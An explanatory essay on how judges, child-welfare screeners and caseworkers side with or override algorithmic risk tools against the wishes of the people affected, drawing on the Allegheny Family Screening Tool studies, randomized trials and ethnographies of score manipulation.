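# When frontline workers side with an algorithm against the people they serve

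## The three parties to a dispute, and how to tell whose side the worker took

Many courts, hospitals, public agencies and companies use computer systems that recommend what to do about a particular person. Some are statistical models that estimate a risk, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, while others are formulas that turn the answers on a form into a number of care hours. A worker usually receives the output and makes the final decision. Officials and vendors call this keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that someone reviews the output and can change the result before it takes effect. They often claim that this is a safeguard. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies on such oversight and argued that most of the evidence is against that claim.

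Whether the arrangement protects anyone depends on what the worker does when the recommendation goes against what the person wants. In a bail hearing, for example, the court's risk tool might score a man facing a theft charge as likely to miss his trial and recommend that he stay in jail. His lawyer asks for release and tells the judge that the man has a job and that his sister will drive him to court. The judge can follow the recommendation or depart from it.

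In a court case, the judge is the intermediary, meaning the frontline worker or manager who receives a system's output and acts on a particular person. The defendant is the person affected, and his stated wish is what his lawyer asks for. A recommendation is adverse if it points to an outcome the person affected does not want, and favourable if it points to one he does want. A dispute is a case in which the recommendation conflicts with the stated wish and the intermediary must choose between them. An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, in either direction.

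### The worker in the middle

The standard account of such workers predates the software. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) defined the street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who deals constantly with citizens, has considerable independence on the job, and can greatly affect their lives. It dealt mainly with police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) extended the idea to social workers, health workers and others. The definition covers only public employees, so it excludes a warehouse manager, who is nonetheless in the same position between a system's output and a particular person.

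Lipsky gave reasons to expect these workers to lean toward their clients or away from them. Most clients did not choose to be clients, and Lipsky held that they have little influence on what workers think the job requires. But many workers are professionally trained to act as advocates, using their knowledge and position to get clients the best treatment the service allows. They must also judge whether clients are truthful and eligible, and time spent on one case leaves less for the others. Lipsky thought these duties were incompatible with advocacy.

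Later research found more leaning towards the client than this might suggest. Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues (2015), in *Coping During Public Service Delivery*, reviewed studies from 1981 to 2014 on how frontline workers deal with stress, and found that they often "move towards clients", which includes bending rules on a client's behalf. An update covering 165 studies, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), linked most of the workers' behaviour to their organisation and its surroundings, and found that personal traits mattered less than the literature had supposed. *Cops, Teachers, Counselors*, a book built on workers' own stories, provides terms for taking sides. It describes two narratives that shape workers' judgments, that of the state agent, who answers to law and policy, and that of the citizen agent, who answers to the person being served. None of this work is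 mainly about algorithms, but it gives reason not to assume that a worker will side with the agency's tool because the agency supplied it.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias means following an automated system's output with too little independent checking. Green divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

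Algorithm aversion means disregarding an automated output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies of it. In one, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Across the studies, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

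Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes about a person or group, and ignoring it otherwise. An official might accept a forecast of poor performance for a teacher from a stereotyped minority but question the same forecast for anyone else.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public, suggests that automation bias and algorithm aversion are separate problems rather than two ends of one scale. Reducing one did not automatically reduce the other. An office can have both at once, and each may need its own remedy.

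All three terms describe how a worker treats the tool, not how the person affected fares. Automation bias harms a defendant the tool wrongly scores as dangerous and helps one it wrongly scores as safe. Algorithm aversion can also get a defendant released or jailed. Selective adherence comes closest to taking a side, because it more often harms the people the worker already thinks badly of.

### Who the worker serves

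The phrase "the people they serve" fits some of these jobs better than others. It fits hospital nursing well, because the patient is both the person affected and the person the nurse is there to help. But a nurse who answers one patient's request has less time for other patients.

In child welfare, the agency serves the child but deals mostly with the parent, and the two may want different things. Lipsky described social workers in Washington state who investigated families and advised judges on whether to remove children, while also counselling the parents, mainly as the child's advocate. He called this a "four-sided relationship" of agency, judge, parents and child. When a parent asks a caseworker to close the file, that may or may not be what the child wants or what is good for the child. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, note that agencies are attacked both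 for harming children they remove and for tragedies in families where they left the child at home. Saying that a caseworker "sided with the family" therefore doesn't specify whether the caseworker sided with the parent or the child.

A judge serves the law and the public, and weighs the defendant's wishes alongside other claims, such as the safety of an alleged victim. An assessor who sets someone's home-care hours works for the programme that pays for them. The warehouse is furthest from the ordinary meaning of service, because the manager serves the employer and the "person served" is the worker under that manager. The worker may want a slower pace or a different shift, but the manager has no duty of advocacy like the one Lipsky found in the professional codes of doctors and social workers. A manager who enforces a productivity target over a worker's protest may be deferring to a computer,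 or may be doing what they would have done without one.

### Four combinations

A recommendation can be adverse or favourable, and the intermediary can follow it or override it.

| | Intermediary follows | Intermediary overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Adverse recommendation** | Sides with the tool, against the person | Sides with the person, against the tool |
| **Favourable recommendation** | Agrees with both | Decides against both |

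Only the top row contains disputes, because in the bottom row the tool and the person favor the same outcome. The easily overlooked bottom right cell includes cases where a judge jails a defendant whom the tool recommended for release. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges do this frequently. They are using their own judgment when they do, so a policy that counts overrides as proof of meaningful oversight would count these too.

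Some decisions don't fit neatly into the table. If the tool recommends detention, the defendant's lawyer asks for unconditional release, and the judge orders release with an ankle monitor, the judge has overridden the tool but given the defendant only part of what he asked for. Researchers need a rule for counting such compromises, and those who use different rules can get different totals from the same files.

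The table doesn't show who was right either. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. A worker who sides with a tool of that quality will often make the better forecast. Green cites high error rates in government tools, biases against women, minorities and people on low incomes, and experiments in which people discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. Who was right therefore has to be judged tool by tool, and even an accurate forecast doesn't settle how much weight the person's own wish should have.

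### Why an agreement rate does not answer the question

The easiest figure for agencies to produce is the agreement rate, which is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. It can be a very poor measure of whose side the workers take.

Suppose a tool issues 1,000 adverse recommendations. Workers override 100 of them, so the agreement rate is 90%. The person affected objects in 200 of the 1,000 cases, and these are the disputes. How often do workers side with the tool in a dispute?

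The answer depends on how many of the 100 overrides were in disputed cases. If all of them were, the tool prevails in 50% of the 200 disputes. If none were, because workers overrode only where they noticed a wrong birth date or a duplicate record, the tool prevails in all 200. In general, if *k* of the overrides were in disputed cases, the tool prevails in (200 − *k*)/200 of the disputes. This equals the agreement rate only when *k* is 20, as would happen if workers overrode at the same rate whether or not anyone objected.

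The range widens as objections become rarer. With 50 objections instead of 200, the same 100 overrides could cover every dispute or none, so a 90% agreement rate would be compatible with the tool prevailing in anywhere from 0% to 100% of disputes.

Mixing adverse and favourable recommendations makes the agreement rate even harder to interpret. A second office might have 500 of each and override 100 in total, which gives the same 90% agreement. If all 100 overrides turn favourable recommendations into unfavourable decisions, every override left someone worse off.

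*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) addressed a version of this problem in the laboratory by using two measures. Participants answered a logic question, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The "agreement fraction" is the share of all final answers that match the system's. The "switch fraction" is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the system's answer. The second measure is limited to disagreements because cases where the two answers matched from the start do not clearly show reliance on the system.

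In the experiment, the decision-maker disagrees with the system, but in a dispute it is the person affected who disagrees, and the decision-maker may have agreed with the system from the start. For example, a judge who would have jailed a defendant anyway has sided with the system but has not deferred to it.

*Knowing About Knowing* also separates good reliance from bad. It measures how often participants switched answers when they were wrong and the advice was right, and how often they kept their answers when the reverse was true. This works for logic questions because they have an answer key, but a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether the defendant would have come to court.

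The count of 200 objections is also somewhat suspect, because it includes only people who knew about the decision in time and spoke up. The other 800 may have been content, or they may never have known there was a recommendation. Lipsky described clients as facing a risk either way, since the agency may overlook them if they wait quietly, and they may antagonise the worker who decides if they demand their rights. Where nobody asks clients anything, the records will contain no disputes, even if a tool goes against thousands of people's wishes.

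### What kinds of evidence there are

Agreement rates are the easiest evidence to get, since an agency that stores both the recommendation and the decision can compute one in an afternoon. They are useful for spotting extremes. If workers followed a tool in every case, they also followed it in every dispute, however many there were.

Studies that compare decisions made with and without a tool can detect its influence. An agreement rate cannot, because a worker may agree with advice that did not change their decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports a laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. *Better Together?* (2025) compared child protection staff working with and without an algorithm, and estimated what the algorithm would have done alone.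 Staff with the algorithm produced smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities in investigations than either staff or the algorithm alone. This is strong evidence for keeping a human in the loop, because it comes from a field trial. But a study of this design need not record what parents asked for.

In direct observation, a researcher watches a dispute, or interviews people who were there, to learn what the system recommended, what the person wanted, what the worker did and why. Saxena and Guha came close to this with a two-year ethnography at an American child welfare agency. They followed how caseworkers collected information about families, entered it into algorithms, and then did extra work to repair the disruption the algorithms caused. This kind of research can find reasons that no database records, but it usually covers one agency at a time, so it gives a poor idea of how common anything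 is.

It is also the scarcest of the three. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that most writing on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. They interviewed 17 software developers about supervising coding agents, which is real work but doesn't involve anyone in the position of a defendant seeking release.

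## Child abuse hotlines: the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page on the county's website, describes it as the first tool of its kind in child welfare. The county has shared its records with outside researchers, who have been able to compare tens of thousands of real decisions from before and after the county introduced the tool. Few studies of human oversight have similar data.

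### From the phone call to the decision

State staff first sort each report by type. If it alleges abuse as Pennsylvania law defines it, the county must investigate. Most other reports concern neglect, and the county can choose whether to investigate them. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined 79,725 of these discretionary reports, known as referrals, from 2010 to 2019. The county investigated 44% of them.

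Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old often comes to school hungry and in dirty clothes. A call screener records the teacher's account and looks up the members of the household in the county's Data Warehouse, which links child welfare records with data from the courts, the jail, public benefits and behavioural health services. The screener then runs the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the whole process, including completing a report for the supervisor, takes 25 to 35 minutes on average.

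For each child in the home, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It uses past records, but not race. The screener sees only the highest score of any child in the home, on a scale from 1 to 20. The score is a ranking, so a 20 means that the child is in the top 5% of predicted risk. In a similar tool for a Colorado county, described in *Better Together?*, a score of 20 corresponded to a 48% chance of removal and a score of 15 to a 14% chance.

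The screener can recommend an investigation ("screening in"), recommend closing the report without one ("screening out"), or ask for a home visit before anyone decides. A supervisor reviews the recommendation. If the county investigates, a different worker, who never sees the score, visits the family and has 60 days to reach a conclusion.

### Two unequal defaults

For most referrals, the tool shows a score and leaves the decision to the screener. At the two ends of the scale, it sets a default, an outcome that stands unless someone takes an extra step to change it. A research review published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services in April 2024 describes the rules. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or less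 and every child is at least seven, the screener sees a "low-risk protocol" notice, and the software defaults to no investigation.

Screening out a high-risk referral requires a supervisor's explicit approval, while screening in a low-risk one does not, as Rittenhouse and colleagues explain. Most parents would presumably rather not be investigated, so for them the high-risk notice is an adverse recommendation and the low-risk notice a favourable one. The approval requirement therefore makes it harder to override the default in a parent's favour than against them.

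The obvious argument for this arrangement is that although an unnecessary investigation is intrusive and can be traumatic, a child left in a dangerous home may be badly hurt. Still, the county was slow to let families benefit from a low score. It added the low-risk protocol in November 2018, more than two years after the tool's launch, and the protocol at first covered just 4% of referrals.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites interviews by Anna Kawakami and colleagues in which some screeners described pressure to follow the tool, including its high-risk default, or a reluctance to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also didn't know which data went into the score. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to see what would change.

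### How often workers override the high-risk default

Workers and supervisors often override the tool's default of investigating high-risk cases. The county's review cites an early study by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of these defaults, then called "mandatory" screen-ins. Later counts are higher. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers screened out 34% of the cases labeled mandatory between August 2016 and December 2017. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the county investigated 63% of 1,494 mandatory referrals from December 2016 to July 2018, which means staff screened out about 550.

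These figures show that some hotline workers contradict the tool. They are weaker evidence of how much it changed decisions, because workers would have investigated many of the same families without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated which referrals from before the launch would have met the tool's high-risk threshold. Workers had investigated 58% of those, and after the launch they investigated 71% of referrals that met the threshold. The tool and its default thus seem to have changed about one in eight decisions about the families with the highest scores.

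The total number of investigations barely changed, most likely because the county was already investigating as many families as it had staff for. The tool mainly changed which families were investigated. The county investigated more of the highest-scoring families and fewer of those with low and moderate scores.

### What workers did when the scores were wrong

For its first two and a half years, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. A fault in the live database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so a family with several earlier reports might look like a family with none. The screeners didn't know about the fault, which the county later disclosed. De-Arteaga and colleagues used it as a natural experiment, comparing the scores that screeners had seen for 11,802 referrals with the scores the model would have produced from correct data. Most of the errors were small.

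Screeners relied on more than the displayed score when deciding which families to investigate. Among families shown with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations appear to have been justified, since more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same range.

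Screeners could do this because they had heard the caller's account and could still see the correct records in the Data Warehouse. Many had also learned to read those records before the tool existed.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 57% of the cases mistakenly labeled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. After adjusting for differences in the allegations and the families, Cheng and Chouldechova found that a score that was too low made an investigation about 12 percentage points more likely than a correct score of the same value, while a score that was too high made it only about 4 points less likely.

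In a fuller version of the faulty-score study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report a slight tendency toward automation bias when a mandatory label appeared in error. The evidence is weak, since there were only 41 such cases and the effect was not statistically significant. They also warn that the fault did not occur at random, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways the data do not record.

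The direction of these corrections matters a great deal to parents. Allegheny's screeners sent investigators to families whose scores were too low far more often than they spared families whose scores were too high. They were right to do so if the children were in danger, and the later services suggest that many of these families did need attention. But the study is often treated as a reason for optimism about humans in the loop, even though the screeners mostly added investigations, which is not what people usually have in mind when they say that a human reviewer protects the person being scored.

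### Newer and more experienced screeners

Screeners who had never done the job without the tool followed it more closely. Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into senior staff, who had worked at the hotline before the tool's launch; junior staff, who had started afterwards; and temporary staff. Across 28,736 referrals, each additional point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points when a senior screener handled the call and 1.1 when a junior one did. From the bottom of the scale to the top, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones.

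Senior screeners investigated more families than their junior colleagues did at every score, which is not what one would expect if experienced workers resisted the algorithm on families' behalf. Supervisors may have given senior screeners harder cases, although the families both groups handled had about the same scores. Experience also made no detectable difference to how well screeners compensated for the faulty scores.

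The study did not measure whether closer agreement with the tool led to better decisions. Its practical warning is that staff turnover is high in child welfare, and as senior screeners leave, fewer people in the office will have learned to judge a referral without a score.

### Racial gaps and error rates

Black residents make up about 13% of Allegheny County's population, but about half of referrals involve a Black child. Critics feared that a model trained on such records would widen this disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues tested this by comparing the gap between Black and White families before and after August 2016. They counted a referral as Black if at least one child on it was Black, and as White if it included a White child and no Black children.

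This method assumes that the gap would have followed its previous trend without the tool. The researchers had a second comparison for removals from home. The county must investigate abuse reports whatever their score, so any change in the racial gap among those reports had to come from something other than the tool.

| Outcome | Gap before the tool (percentage points) | Reduction after the tool |
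|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all neglect referrals | 10.9 | 3.3 points (31%) |
| Investigation, similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 | 3.1 points (48%) |
| Investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | 6.0 points (65%) |
| Removal within three months | 3.7 | 1.9 points (51%) |
| Removal within three months, with abuse reports as the comparison | 3.5 | 1.7 points (48%) |

The gap shrank most among families with the highest scores, who are most likely to fall under the high-risk default. This suggests that the default caused much of the reduction by leaving screeners less room to treat similar families differently. The reduction among these families also lasted, while the gap across all referrals fell sharply in the first year and then partly came back. The estimate in the table's final row is the least certain, since it is significant only at the 10% level.

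Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated error rates, since the gap could have narrowed because decisions got worse. They counted a false negative when the county screened out a referral and a child on it entered foster care within six months. The false negative rate fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for White families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. They counted a false positive when the county investigated and no child entered foster care within six months. The false positive rate fell by about 4% for both groups. When they instead defined a false positive as an investigation that confirmed none of the allegations, the rate fell by 18% for both.

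Among families with the highest scores, by contrast, false negatives fell but investigations that led to no removal became more common. Both changes are expected when a rule sends nearly everyone above a threshold to an investigator, because investigators then find more children in serious danger and also visit more homes from which no child needs to be taken. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unneeded investigation does. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that a missed case is likely to be much more harmful, and that families may receive useful help even when no child is removed. Foster care is also an imperfect test of who was right, because removal decisions can be mistaken or biased.

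Two of the paper's three authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, helped build the tool. They disclose that the county hired them for that work, that they still work with the county on other projects, and that they have interests in a data analytics company. These ties make agreement from other researchers more valuable, though they don't refute the results. Other researchers' agreement is only partial.

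*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which the county commissioned from Stanford University, compared about 31,000 children from before the tool's launch with about 34,000 from after it. Investigations became better targeted, in that a larger share led to further action or were followed by another report within 60 days. Part of this improvement faded, and did so faster for Black children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. The tool also halted a decline in the rate of investigations, and this effect was larger for Black children than overall.

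The Stanford evaluation poses a problem for the 2026 study as well. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the launch did not coincide with other changes in how the county screened reports, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several. For example, staff had been required to visit any home with a child under seven before screening out the report, and in 2016 the county narrowed this rule to children under four. Such a change would distort the racial comparison only if it affected Black and White families differently.

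Fogliato and colleagues found no narrowing of the racial gap. In their data, from 2015 to 2017, the county investigated 68% of referrals involving Black children and 59% of other referrals before the tool's launch. Afterwards it investigated 62% and 53%, the same nine-point gap. Their estimate for the highest-risk cases pointed towards a smaller gap, but it was too imprecise to be strong evidence. The 2026 study has more years of data and a more reliable way of comparing scores over time. It seems likely that the tool narrowed the gap among the highest-scoring families, and less certain that it did so among all families. None of these studies found that it widened the overall racial gap in investigations.

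### Whether the workers or the tool reduced the disparities

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a 2022 paper by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, credits the workers with reducing the disparities. It compares the decisions workers made using the tool with those the tool would have made alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that this comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to operate without human supervision. They compare the workers' decisions with those made before the tool existed.

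The reply is a good defense of the county's decision to adopt the tool, since the real alternative was to continue without one. It is less convincing about what the workers contribute. Measuring that requires an estimate of what would happen without the workers, which will be theoretical in any county that keeps humans in charge.

Using their own data, Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated the highest-scoring families, keeping the total number of investigations the same, it would have investigated 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of the others. This gap of 15 percentage points compares with 9 under the workers' actual decisions. The gap between poor neighbourhoods and others would have been 11 points with the tool alone and was about 1 point in practice. Workers narrowed these gaps by considering things other than the score for all families,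 not by overriding the tool more readily for Black or poor families.

The two claims are compatible because workers can reduce the disparities in a tool's raw output while the tool makes the workers more consistent with one another. The Allegheny data support the first effect fairly well, and the second mainly for families near the high-risk threshold.

### Randomized trials in other counties

All the Allegheny studies have to infer the tool's effect from a change over time or from an accident. *Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, instead reports a randomized trial, which ran for 17 months from November 2020 in Larimer County, Colorado, and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and reached a unanimous decision. The teams could look up the score for about half of the households, chosen at random, and the software showed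 no score for the rest.

Vaithianathan and colleagues also built this tool, but it had no default and no approval rule. Looking at the score was optional, and the teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Yet the teams did not carry out more investigations overall, and a high score did not make them more likely to investigate a family. Notes from their discussions suggest that, with the score, the teams spent less effort piecing together a family's history and gave more attention to the new allegation and to changes in the home.

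This trial provides the best evidence that a risk score can help children, and the workers in it did not defer to the score. Measuring only how often they agreed with the score would have missed the benefit. The trial's racial results should be read more cautiously because only 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children far more often than other children, and this difference nearly disappeared among teams with the tool.

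*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a newer trial, which randomized 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to a score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, with no sign that it widened racial disparities. Here the supervisors do seem to have moved toward the score. Presumably, some parents lost custody of a child as a result and some children were safer.

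### The parent's absence from screening

None of this research shows a worker choosing between the tool and a parent, because the parent is almost never the caller. In the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues used, about 320 of nearly 80,000 neglect referrals (0.4%) were self-reports. Agencies made 22% of the referrals, schools 13% and the police 12%. Another 17% came from family members, but a grandmother or an estranged father who calls the hotline is not speaking for the parent the report is about.

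Parents also take no part in the screening decision, which the screener and supervisor normally make before anyone from the county has spoken to the parents about the report. In the Colorado trial, families whom the team screened out often never learned that anyone had reported them. The child whom the process is meant to protect doesn't speak at this stage either.

A screener who follows a high score is deferring to it or agreeing with it, but is not rejecting a parent's request, and an override doesn't grant one. The 550 or so high-risk families whom the county left alone had not persuaded anyone to do so. It is reasonable to describe the high-risk default as adverse to parents if we assume that most of these families would have been pleased to be left alone, but that is the researcher's assumption and not something a parent said.

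The county doesn't let investigators see the score, which is a sensible way to stop a high number from influencing what they notice in the home. But it also means that no one who sees the score hears from the parent. If a family's score is wrong because of an old or mistaken record, the parent has no chance to point this out to anyone using it. By contrast, when caseworkers complete an assessment tool during their work with a family, the same person can see the assessment and hear from the parent.

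### Objections from families and the county's answer

Families have said more about the tool in research interviews than in the process itself. A 2022 study by Logan Stapleton and colleagues, summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, drew on seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers, social workers and managers of nonprofit agencies. The response was mostly negative. Participants thought predictive models widen the surveillance of families and make child welfare more punitive and less supportive. They believed the models perpetuate racism, and they wanted demographic factors and postal codes kept out of them. Some said the county would do more good by giving the money to families. They also asked for affected families to have more say in how such tools are used.

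The Allegheny model's use of behavioural health histories and public benefits records raises a related worry, particularly for parents with disabilities. If a mother once sought treatment for depression through a county service, the model can use that record, whether or not the illness affects how she looks after her children. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention the broader concern that a tool built on public records may count against people who have asked the government for help. The developers of the Colorado tool left disability out of its inputs.

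In its review, the county concludes that the concerns from the discussion groups "did not appear justified". On racism, it points out that participants had not seen the evidence that racial gaps had narrowed, and that some of their comments were about child welfare in general. The studies give this point some support. But a narrower gap does not address the objection to surveillance, because a gap can narrow when the county investigates more White families. Rittenhouse and colleagues think something like this happened, since their error rates are consistent with the tool having added high-risk White families to the pool of investigations.

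Allegheny County says its process before and after the launch included community engagement, an outside evaluation and an independent ethical analysis, which found the tool appropriate largely because it was more accurate than the earlier approach. In its review, the county promises better training for new screeners, feedback on their overrides, a clearer display of the score, and research into the tool's effects on child safety. These measures are aimed at staff or researchers, and they do not include the larger role for families that the discussion groups asked for, or any way for a parent to respond to a score before the county acts on it.

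## Child welfare casework: assessments made with the family present

Once a child welfare case is open, a caseworker meets the parents, the child and any foster parents, and fills in assessment forms based on what they say. Software turns the answers into a score or a recommendation. Allegheny's hotline tool uses county records, but in these assessments the caseworker supplies the inputs. A caseworker who dislikes the result can therefore change the answers instead of openly overriding it.

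### How one form sets a child's placement and a foster parent's pay

The most detailed account comes from Wisconsin, where the state hires private agencies to manage cases and requires them to use certain tools. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena and colleagues spent eight months at an agency serving about 900 families, observing 55 team meetings and interviewing 20 staff. Saxena and Guha's two-year ethnography covered 80 meetings in the same child welfare system.

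Staff used four tools. One screened foster children for the risk of sex trafficking, one tracked obstacles to finding a child a permanent home, and one guided team discussions of trauma. The fourth, Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), had the most direct consequences for families. Its 104 items mainly cover the child's behaviour over the past 30 days. A caseworker completes it within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months.

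The designers of CANS meant it to help professionals reach a shared understanding of a child's needs. The state later began using it for three decisions. The software recommends mental health services, sets the level of foster home on a scale from 1 to 5, and calculates how much the state pays the foster parents. Children with greater needs are assigned to foster parents with more training, who are paid more.

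Caseworkers are supposed to interview teachers and others who know the child. Fourteen of the 20 staff told Saxena and colleagues that caseloads were too high to allow this, so caseworkers spoke only to the foster parents, whose pay depends on their answers.

### Foster parents who dispute the rate

When foster parents think their payment rate is too low, caseworkers raise the child's scores so that the software produces a higher rate. This is the clearest documented conflict in casework between a person's stated wish and a score, and the caseworker sides with the person. One supervisor told Saxena and Guha about foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and demanded the same for the next.

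Caseworkers had reasons to give in. Good foster homes are scarce, and children who move repeatedly tend to do worse. Staff also thought that the basic rate was too low and that the formula penalized foster parents for helping a child settle, because the child's score then falls at the next assessment and so does their pay.

Some of the altered scores were probably more accurate than honest ones would have been. One consultant described a child who became so severely ill every holiday season that a foster parent had to leave a job to provide full-time care. The form had no place for a predictable need that had not yet appeared, so staff raised the scores in advance.

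Other score changes were harder to defend. Exaggerated scores sent children to therapy they did not need, at the expense of an underfunded system. Sometimes the software recommended a residential centre with no openings, so staff changed the scores and placed the child in a group home or foster home poorly equipped to help. They were responding to a shortage, and there is no sign that the child had asked for the placement.

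The assessment affects the child as well as the foster parent. A higher rate may keep a child in a stable home, but the child's file then describes them as more troubled than they are. These accounts hardly mention the children's own wishes. One supervisor complained that staff were using the tool to "barter off children".

It is not clear how common this was. Half of the staff whom Saxena and colleagues interviewed said that new caseworkers learned from colleagues how to manipulate the scores, which suggests an established practice, but this does not show how many assessments were altered. Most interviewees in the longer study were supervisors or consultants, and only two were case managers, who deal with families directly.

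### Why a changed answer hides an override

Suppose honest answers about a boy would produce a rate of $900. His foster parents ask for $1,200 and say they may have to give him up otherwise. The caseworker marks two of his behaviours as more serious than they are, and the software returns $1,200. The agency's database now shows both a recommendation and a payment of $1,200.

When a caseworker's altered answers turn an adverse recommendation into a favourable one, the caseworker has overridden the tool, but the record shows agreement and no dispute. If caseworkers did this in 200 of 1,000 assessments and never openly departed from a recommendation, the agreement rate would be 100%, even though they had in effect overridden the tool in a fifth of cases. So if workers can change the inputs, even perfect agreement doesn't show that they sided with the tool.

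A hidden override can also work against the person being assessed. An investigator who has already decided that a mother is dangerous can resolve every doubtful item against her. The file will then show a high score that seems to support the decision independently, and her lawyer will find that score harder to challenge than an investigator's opinion.

Many items call for judgment, so a generous answer is not always an override. A program director at the Wisconsin agency rejected the word "gaming" and compared CANS to any other government policy, which staff "bend... however necessary to make it work for the people". To tell interpretation from manipulation, a researcher would need a second, independent assessment of the same child, or a log of the changes a caseworker made before submitting the form.

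Staff manipulated the agency's trauma tool, 7ei, much less. Teams score the child and caregivers on seven areas, such as relationships and the ability to regulate emotions, then discuss what to do. The scores do not determine anyone's pay or placement. Managers had refused to combine them into a single index because they expected staff to manipulate any number that a decision depended on. Staff liked the tool, but it required extensive training and regular meetings, and it could not help a family if the district attorney opposed reunification.

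### Workers who decide first and score afterwards

Investigators face a similar choice with risk assessments. For *All Unhappy Families*, Bosk (2015) interviewed 35 child protection workers in a state that required them to use Structured Decision Making, a set of forms then used in more than 30 American states. The worker first decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. If it does, the risk score largely determines what follows. A high score puts the perpetrator on a state registry of abusers and makes services compulsory, and the top level leads to a petition to remove the child.

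Eleven of the 35 workers said they decided first and completed the risk form afterwards, adjusting their answers if necessary. The other 24 felt bound by the score. Of those 24, 11 resented it and 13 welcomed it as protection against bias and against the burden of deciding alone.

These numbers describe how workers saw their job, so they can't be used to calculate how often forms were altered. Workers' estimates of how often the form conflicted with their own view varied widely. One worker who decided first said the form matched his view 99.9% of the time and that he "fixed" it when it didn't. Another said the two conflicted 60% of the time. A worker who felt bound by the score said it led her to act differently about once every two months.

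White men and workers with long experience were more likely to say they adjusted the form, while Black women and newer staff were more likely to defer. The sample was a small group of volunteers, though the pattern for experience resembles the one among Allegheny's screeners. If the pattern holds more widely, the meaning of a parent's score depends partly on which worker fills in the form.

Research in Australia also found that workers did not let the forms guide them. Gillingham and Humphreys (2009), in *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools*, observed how staff in Queensland used four Structured Decision Making tools during intake and investigation. Staff did not use the tools as the designers intended, and the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. Gillingham reported in a separate paper that the family risk form did not help with decisions at all and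 that workers regarded it as "just another form to fill in". Queensland has kept the system, and under Child Safety's *Structured Decision Making* policy, staff must use it together with professional judgment.

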